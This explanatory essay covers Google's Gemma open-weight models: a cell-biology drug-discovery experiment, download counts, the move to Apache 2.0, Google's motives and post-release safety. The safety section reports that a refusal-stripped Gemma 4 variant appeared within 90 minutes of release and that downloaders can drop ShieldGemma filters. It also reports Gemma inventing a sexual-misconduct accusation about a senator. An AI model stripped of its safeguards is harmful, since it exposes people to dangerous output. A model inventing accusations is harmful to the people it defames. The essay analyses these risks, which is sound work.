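C2S-Scale is the most ambitious scientific use of Gemma that Google has publicized. Researchers at Yale and Google built it to interpret data on individual cells. Laboratory instruments can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. The researchers turned each cell's measurements into a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from most to least active. A language model can then learn from these lists much as it learns from ordinary sentences.

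They trained the model on over a billion tokens of biological text and data from more than 50 million human and mouse cells. The largest version has 27 billion parameters and started from Gemma 2.

The cancer experiment, which Google described in October 2025, concerned tumours that the immune system overlooks. Immune cells look for signs of disease in the protein fragments that cells display on their surface, and some tumour cells display too few. Interferon, a protein that cells use as an alarm signal, makes them display more, but some tumours contain only a little of it. The researchers wanted a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal and have little effect where there was none.

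They had the model predict the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in two settings. One used data from patients' tumours with immune cells and some interferon present, and the other used data from isolated cancer cells. They then looked for drugs predicted to have a strong effect only in the first setting. Between 10% and 30% of the hits already had some support in published research. The others included silmitasertib, an existing experimental cancer drug that blocks an enzyme called CK2. Google found no earlier report of the drug increasing this display.

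The researchers tested the prediction on human neuroendocrine cells, a type missing from the model's training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon alone had a modest effect. Together, they increased it by about 50%. These results fit the prediction well, including the less obvious part, that the drug would do nothing by itself.

The experiment tested the combination only on cells in a dish, not in animals or patients, and did not show that immune cells would go on to attack a tumour. People also did much of the scientific reasoning, because they chose the question and designed the comparison that singled out silmitasertib. Google publicized one successful candidate, so outsiders can't tell how often the model's predictions fail.

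Farabet and Lacombe called it the first time an AI system had produced new mechanistic therapeutic pathways that were then verified in living cells. TNW's *Google says Gemma has passed a billion downloads* notes that the claim comes from Google's announcement and that TNW had not verified it. The claim depends heavily on the word "pathways", because in 2020 MIT researchers used a neural network to find the antibiotic halicin, which later cured infections in mice.

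Gemma's own contribution is also unclear. The Yale group had earlier applied the same method to GPT-2, an older open model from OpenAI. Gemma was a much larger model that they could retrain on cell data, but other open-weight models might have worked just as well.

### What a billion downloads means

Google has announced ever larger totals for Gemma.

| Date | Downloads | Variants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
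| March 2025 | 100 million | 60,000 | Farabet and Warkentin |
| May 2025 | 150 million | 70,000 | Sanseviero, on X |
| June 2025 | 160 million | Not given | Sanseviero and Ballantyne |
| 2 April 2026 | 400 million | 100,000 | Gemma 4 announcement |
| A week later | 500 million | 100,000 | Sanseviero's keynote |
| August 2026 | 1 billion | 100,000 | Farabet and Lacombe |

All of these are minimums, since Google says "over" or "more than" each time.

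Hugging Face counts downloads by requests for particular files, not by the number of people using a model. A developer who downloads the same model on three computers adds three to the count, and an automated test that downloads a fresh copy every night adds hundreds in a year. But a company can download Gemma once and serve it to a million customers. TNW points out that Hugging Face's figures also leave out private deployments and copies that people get elsewhere.

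Google has not published how it counts downloads or which sites it includes. In July, Pichai (2026) celebrated 900 million downloads in *1B next!*, and one reader asked whether the total came from Google installing the model with its Chrome browser. Gus Martins, a developer relations engineer at Google, wrote in August that the billion downloads did not include Chrome or Android. That removes the most serious suspicion, but it doesn't explain what the figure includes.

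The April download totals of 400 million and 500 million can't both have been up to date. They would mean 100 million downloads in a week, or about 14 million a day, whereas the July and August totals work out to fewer than 4 million a day. Gemma 4 can't account for the difference, since Sanseviero put downloads of it and models based on it at 10 million in that first week. Most likely the announcement used an old figure, or the two counts covered different sites. Sanseviero also had to correct an outdated download total on a slide during the talk, so several totals were in use even inside Google.

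Latent Space gave far lower download counts that same week: 2 million for Gemma 4, 6.7 million for Gemma 3 over the previous year, and 1.4 million for Gemma 2 since its launch. These add up to about 10 million, a fortieth of the total Google had just announced. Latent Space did not explain its method either. It may have counted only Google's original files on Hugging Face, while Sanseviero's 10 million for Gemma 4 explicitly included models derived from it. Compressed or fine-tuned copies made by others could explain much of the fivefold gap for Gemma 4, but it is unclear whether they could explain the fortyfold gap between the totals.

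The count of variants has similar problems. It includes compressed copies as well as fine-tunes, so one person who uploads the same model at six levels of compression can add six variants without any further training. It leaves out fine-tunes that companies keep private. Google's figure also stayed at "more than 100,000" from April to August while downloads doubled, which suggests nobody updated it.

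Alibaba claimed in August 2026 that more than 300,000 models had been derived from Qwen, but Hugging Face found 151,448 on its own site. Qwen is ahead of Gemma on either count. Hugging Face also recorded about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 alone, twice the total Google claimed for Gemma since 2024.

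## What Google opens, on what terms and why

Google gives away small and medium-sized language models and charges for access to its strongest ones. The largest Gemma 4 model has 31 billion parameters. Google does not let others modify Gemini Nano, even though it is small enough to run on phones.

### Where Google draws the line

Google's launch post, *Gemma 4: Byte for byte, the most capable open models* (2026), presented the two families as complementary and explained Gemma's sizes by the hardware they fit. At 16 bits, either of the two largest models fits on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed copies fit on consumer graphics cards. Sanseviero made a similar case in the April 2026 keynote, stressing, according to AI Engineer, that Gemma had improved over three generations without getting bigger. That is nearly right, since the largest model grew from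 27 to 31 billion parameters.

The best closed models are not far ahead of Gemma in ordinary conversation. On the website Arena, people pick the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into ratings. In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B had 1451 points and the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had 1508, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*. By the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Gemma's answer to Claude's about 42% of the time. Sanseviero treated Arena as an imperfect guide to what people like in a conversation, not as a full measure of coding ability or reliability as an agent.

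Google may have come close to releasing a larger Gemma 4 model. On 2 April, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, announced Gemma 4 on X in a post that reportedly listed a model with 124 billion parameters. The mention soon disappeared. In the Reddit post *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, cgs019283 wondered whether the model had beaten Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of the cheaper Gemini models. Interconnects also mentioned a rumoured Gemma model with over 100 billion parameters.

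A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, so it runs faster than other models of its size, though all its parameters still take up memory. The released 26-billion-parameter model is an MoE that uses 3.8 billion parameters per token. A 124-billion-parameter model would take up 248 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and need four H100 chips to hold it. At 4 bits it would need at least 62 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming card but would fit on a desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of shared memory.

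On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a Google engineer writing as canyon289 asked which model sizes would be most useful. Several people requested models of 120 to 200 billion parameters. One of them was running a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on two professional graphics cards. He or she objected to Google's single-H100 target because most people do not own an H100. Others wanted smaller models for 16-gigabyte cards. Another user asked whether the 124-billion-parameter model had been "too good or not good enough", but nobody in the thread answered.

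Its likely ability is hard to estimate. One Reddit user, quoted by Latent Space, used a rule of thumb that multiplies total parameters by active ones and takes the square root. By that rule, a rumoured version with 120 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active, would match an ordinary 42-billion-parameter model. But the rule works badly for Gemma. It equates the 26-billion-parameter model with an ordinary one of about 10 billion, yet the 26-billion model beat the ordinary 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on most of Google's tests.

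No larger Gemma had appeared by early December 2026, and Google does not seem to have explained the deletion. In June, Lacombe and Martins (2026) presented a model for laptops in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*. DiffusionGemma, with 26 billion parameters, came out the same month. The newest release is CellGemma, a specialized model that Razzaq (2026) covered in *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response*.

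The theory that Google was protecting Gemini is plausible, because a strong free model could take customers from a cheap paid one. But nobody outside Google has published test scores for the missing model, and Dean may have mentioned something unfinished. Other companies do release much larger models, such as China's DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

### From Google's terms to Apache 2.0

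Until Gemma 4, anyone who downloaded a Gemma model had to accept the Gemma Terms of Use, a contract Google wrote. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that dates from 2004 and is familiar to company lawyers.

| | Gemma Terms of Use | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful use that is not on Google's prohibited list | Any purpose |
| Google's power over users | May restrict use that it reasonably believes breaks the terms, "remotely or otherwise"; may end the licence after a breach, and the user must then delete the model | Copyright permission is irrevocable; patent permission ends for anyone who sues over patents in the work |
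| Duties when sharing a copy or derived model | Supply the terms, bind recipients to the use restrictions, mark changed files | Supply the licence, mark changed files, keep existing notices |
| Models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it | Count as derived models | Not mentioned |

The list of prohibited uses included plainly harmful acts, but also most sexually explicit material and automated decisions in fields such as finance, employment and healthcare. A bank that wanted to use Gemma to help assess loan applications would have needed a lawyer to determine whether the list allowed it.

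The duty to pass on the restrictions affected everyone who later used a model built on Gemma. If a start-up fine-tuned Gemma 3 and a hospital then adapted the start-up's model, the hospital had to accept Google's restrictions too. Google dropped this duty with Gemma 4. Willison gave the example of Ornith-1.0, a family of programming models that the company DeepReinforce built on Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 and released under the even shorter MIT licence.

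Gemma always had open weights, since anyone who accepted the terms could download the parameters. It was not open source under the most widely used definition, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains that definition, does not accept licences that rule out particular fields of use. In 2024 Willison described Gemma 2 as "openly licensed (though definitely not open source)", and later called the terms "janky". Interconnects called them "horrible" and argued that larger companies adopt models slowly when lawyers have to approve them first.

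Sanseviero presented the new licence as a response to developers who had asked for a conventional open-source licence after earlier releases. Google's launch post gave the same explanation: "You gave us feedback, and we listened." In a companion post, *Expanding the Gemmaverse with Apache 2.0* (2026), Google promised that developers would no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service", a fair description of its own earlier contract.

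The requests were real, but they probably had more influence because developers could use other companies' models. Qwen 3.5 was already available under Apache 2.0, and Interconnects credited mostly Chinese labs with setting the standard that American companies were now following.

Even now, not everyone would call Gemma 4 open source. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI also requires the training code and detailed information about the training data. The technical report describes the main training data in a single sentence, listing web documents, code, images and audio, with a cutoff date of January 2025. Developers can change and share Gemma 4 but could not rebuild it. The most precise description is "an open-weight model under an open-source licence".

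Google gave up some legal power over misuse when it changed the licence, but the practical loss was probably small. It could never have switched off a copy of Gemma on an offline computer. An anonymous scammer could ignore the old restrictions, which mostly affected companies that read and follow contracts.

### What Google gets from a free model

Training these models is expensive. Google used 10,240 of its own AI chips to train the 31-billion-parameter model, which anyone can now use for free. Farabet and Lacombe described the original goal as helping developers build responsible AI applications anywhere, which doesn't explain what the company gets in return.

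In its licensing post, Google wrote that open technology benefits the company as well as its users and the wider world. Its examples included Android and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. Google gives away the core software for both and earns money from related products, such as the Android app store and a managed version of Kubernetes on its cloud.

In the keynote, Sanseviero gave reasons that concern users, such as their control over where the model runs. Developers who like Gemma may later pay for Gemini, which would benefit Google, but he does not appear to have given this as a reason.

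Google benefits more directly on phones. Android developers could try Gemma 4 in a preview of AICore, the part of Android that runs AI models on the phone. Google said that what they built would also work with Gemini Nano 4, the next version of its own phone model, so app makers who experiment with Gemma are also preparing their apps for Gemini. Sanseviero said that Google had included Android-related data and tests in Gemma's training. Helping Android developers was therefore evidently one aim of the model, though this doesn't show that it was a reason to release the weights.

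Sanseviero spoke more directly about national and regional language models. He mentioned the Indian company Sarvam in connection with India's investment in start-ups that build models for its official languages. Google makes a similar argument, which it calls "digital sovereignty". It cites Ukraine, where Gemma helps automate state licensing, and Project Navarasa, which it says is expanding across India's 22 official languages. In 2024, Riviere and colleagues reported that an earlier version of Navarasa covered 15 languages.

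Google's strongest reason to release open weights may be to reach governments that refuse to send citizens' records to an American company's servers. These governments cannot use Gemini in the ordinary way, but they can run Gemma on their own computers. Google can then also offer them Sovereign Cloud, a paid service for customers with strict rules about where their data goes.

Outside analysts tend to emphasize money. *The real reason Google gave away Gemma 4*, a blog post, describes the free model as the top of a sales funnel for paid cloud services. Google does sell services around Gemma. On the day of the release, Seroter (2026), chief evangelist at Google Cloud, recommended running Gemma 4 on Google Cloud to businesses that need to keep their data within secure boundaries. But Google can lose these customers to other companies, because Apache 2.0 lets any company host the model. In June,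 for example, NVIDIA was offering DiffusionGemma free on its own service.

Competition is the other common explanation. According to the encyclopedia article *Gemma (language model)*, several publications interpreted the first Gemma as a response to Meta, which had already released its Llama models. By 2026 the main competitors were Chinese. Every open-weight model that the technical report lists above Gemma 4 31B on Arena came from a Chinese company. Interconnects noted that some businesses care whether a model comes from China, and expected many to adopt Gemma 4 partly because it is American.

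When a Hacker News user suggested that Llama and Qwen set the standard Gemma had to meet, canyon289 replied that Google's position allowed it to "chart our own path". That seems doubtful, since Google ended up with the same licence terms as Qwen. Sanseviero gave neither cloud sales nor Chinese competition as a motive in his keynote, as AI Engineer reported it.

### Safety after the download

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter requests, block users and replace the model if something goes wrong. It can't do any of this with a copy someone has downloaded. Users can also quickly train away a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Latent Space reported a Reddit post describing a modified version of Gemma 4 E2B that rarely refused, made within 90 minutes of the official release. The post was promoting the method, so it may exaggerate the result, but the speed is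 believable.

Mesnard and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that Gemma lacked a "layer of defense". They relied instead on filtered training data, standard safety tests and red teaming, in which staff try to provoke harmful behaviour before release.

In 2024 and 2025, Google also argued that the releases would make little difference to overall risk. Riviere and colleagues, writing about Gemma 2, expected a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and more powerful open models already existed, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* repeats this almost word for word. The argument is reasonable for a single release, because someone who wants a powerful model for a harmful purpose will probably choose the most powerful one available. But every company with a model slightly behind the leader can make the same argument, and it doesn't account for the combined effect of all their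 releases. It also leaves out people who need a model that runs on a phone or a cheap computer, for whom a small Gemma may well be the best choice.

The Gemma 4 report does not repeat the argument, although much larger open models still existed. If Google still accepted that argument, safety would be a weak reason to withhold the 124-billion-parameter model, because Alibaba had already released a Qwen model of almost the same size.

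For Gemma 4, Google relied more on its own testing. The Gemma Team ran the same safety evaluations on the models as on Gemini, without separate safety filters, so the results reflect the models themselves. The team reported few violations of Google's policies, which cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It also reported major improvements over earlier Gemma models in every category, with few unjustified refusals.

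Testing without filters is the right choice for a model that people will download. But the report gives no violation rates, so readers can't tell how few "minimal" violations were or compare Gemma with other models. It also doesn't describe any tests of the model after someone had trained it to stop refusing. The results are therefore some evidence about the safety of the copy that Google published, but little evidence about the one that appeared 90 minutes later.

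Filtering the training data could give more lasting protection, because adding knowledge a model lacks is harder than removing its tendency to refuse. Google filtered out certain personal information and tried to reduce unsafe output. Google does not claim in the report that this removed dangerous technical knowledge, and Gemma 4 has far more scientific knowledge than its predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the largest model scored 84.3%, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3 27B, though the newer model could reason step by step before answering.

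Google also offers ShieldGemma, a family of classifiers that check text or images against a content policy. ShieldGemma 2 has 4 billion parameters and labels images as dangerous, sexually explicit or violent. A developer can run one of these classifiers alongside a chatbot and block whatever it flags. Sanseviero recommended ShieldGemma for this in the keynote. It is useful for a school that wants to protect students from its own chatbot, but it doesn't stop someone who downloads Gemma to cause harm, because they can leave the classifier out.

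The Gemma Team also promised to monitor how people use the models after release. It can look at variants that people publish on sites such as Hugging Face, but it cannot see what people do with the models on their own computers.

A US senator's complaint showed that hosted and downloaded models can be controlled differently. In late October 2025, Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google that Gemma had answered a question about her with an invented accusation of sexual misconduct. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, saying it had never intended the model as a consumer tool for factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma through the Gemini API, and the weights remained available for download.

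The removal made it harder for a casual visitor to get a false answer from Gemma, but every existing copy of the model could still produce the same kind of statement. The model had made something up with its safeguards intact, and refusal training and tests for hate speech do little to prevent that. The withdrawal was temporary. Google offered the two largest Gemma 4 models in AI Studio when it released them in April 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Google Gemma Open Models* (2026), the official documentation site, links to the larger one there.

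Sanseviero has said little in public about the risks of open weights. The keynote covered ShieldGemma but, in AI Engineer's account, did not mention that Google cannot recall a released model or that users can remove its safeguards. This omission is not evidence of Sanseviero's opinion, since the talk lasted about fourteen minutes and was about what developers could build. The safety sections of the technical reports are not evidence of it either, since they are team documents.
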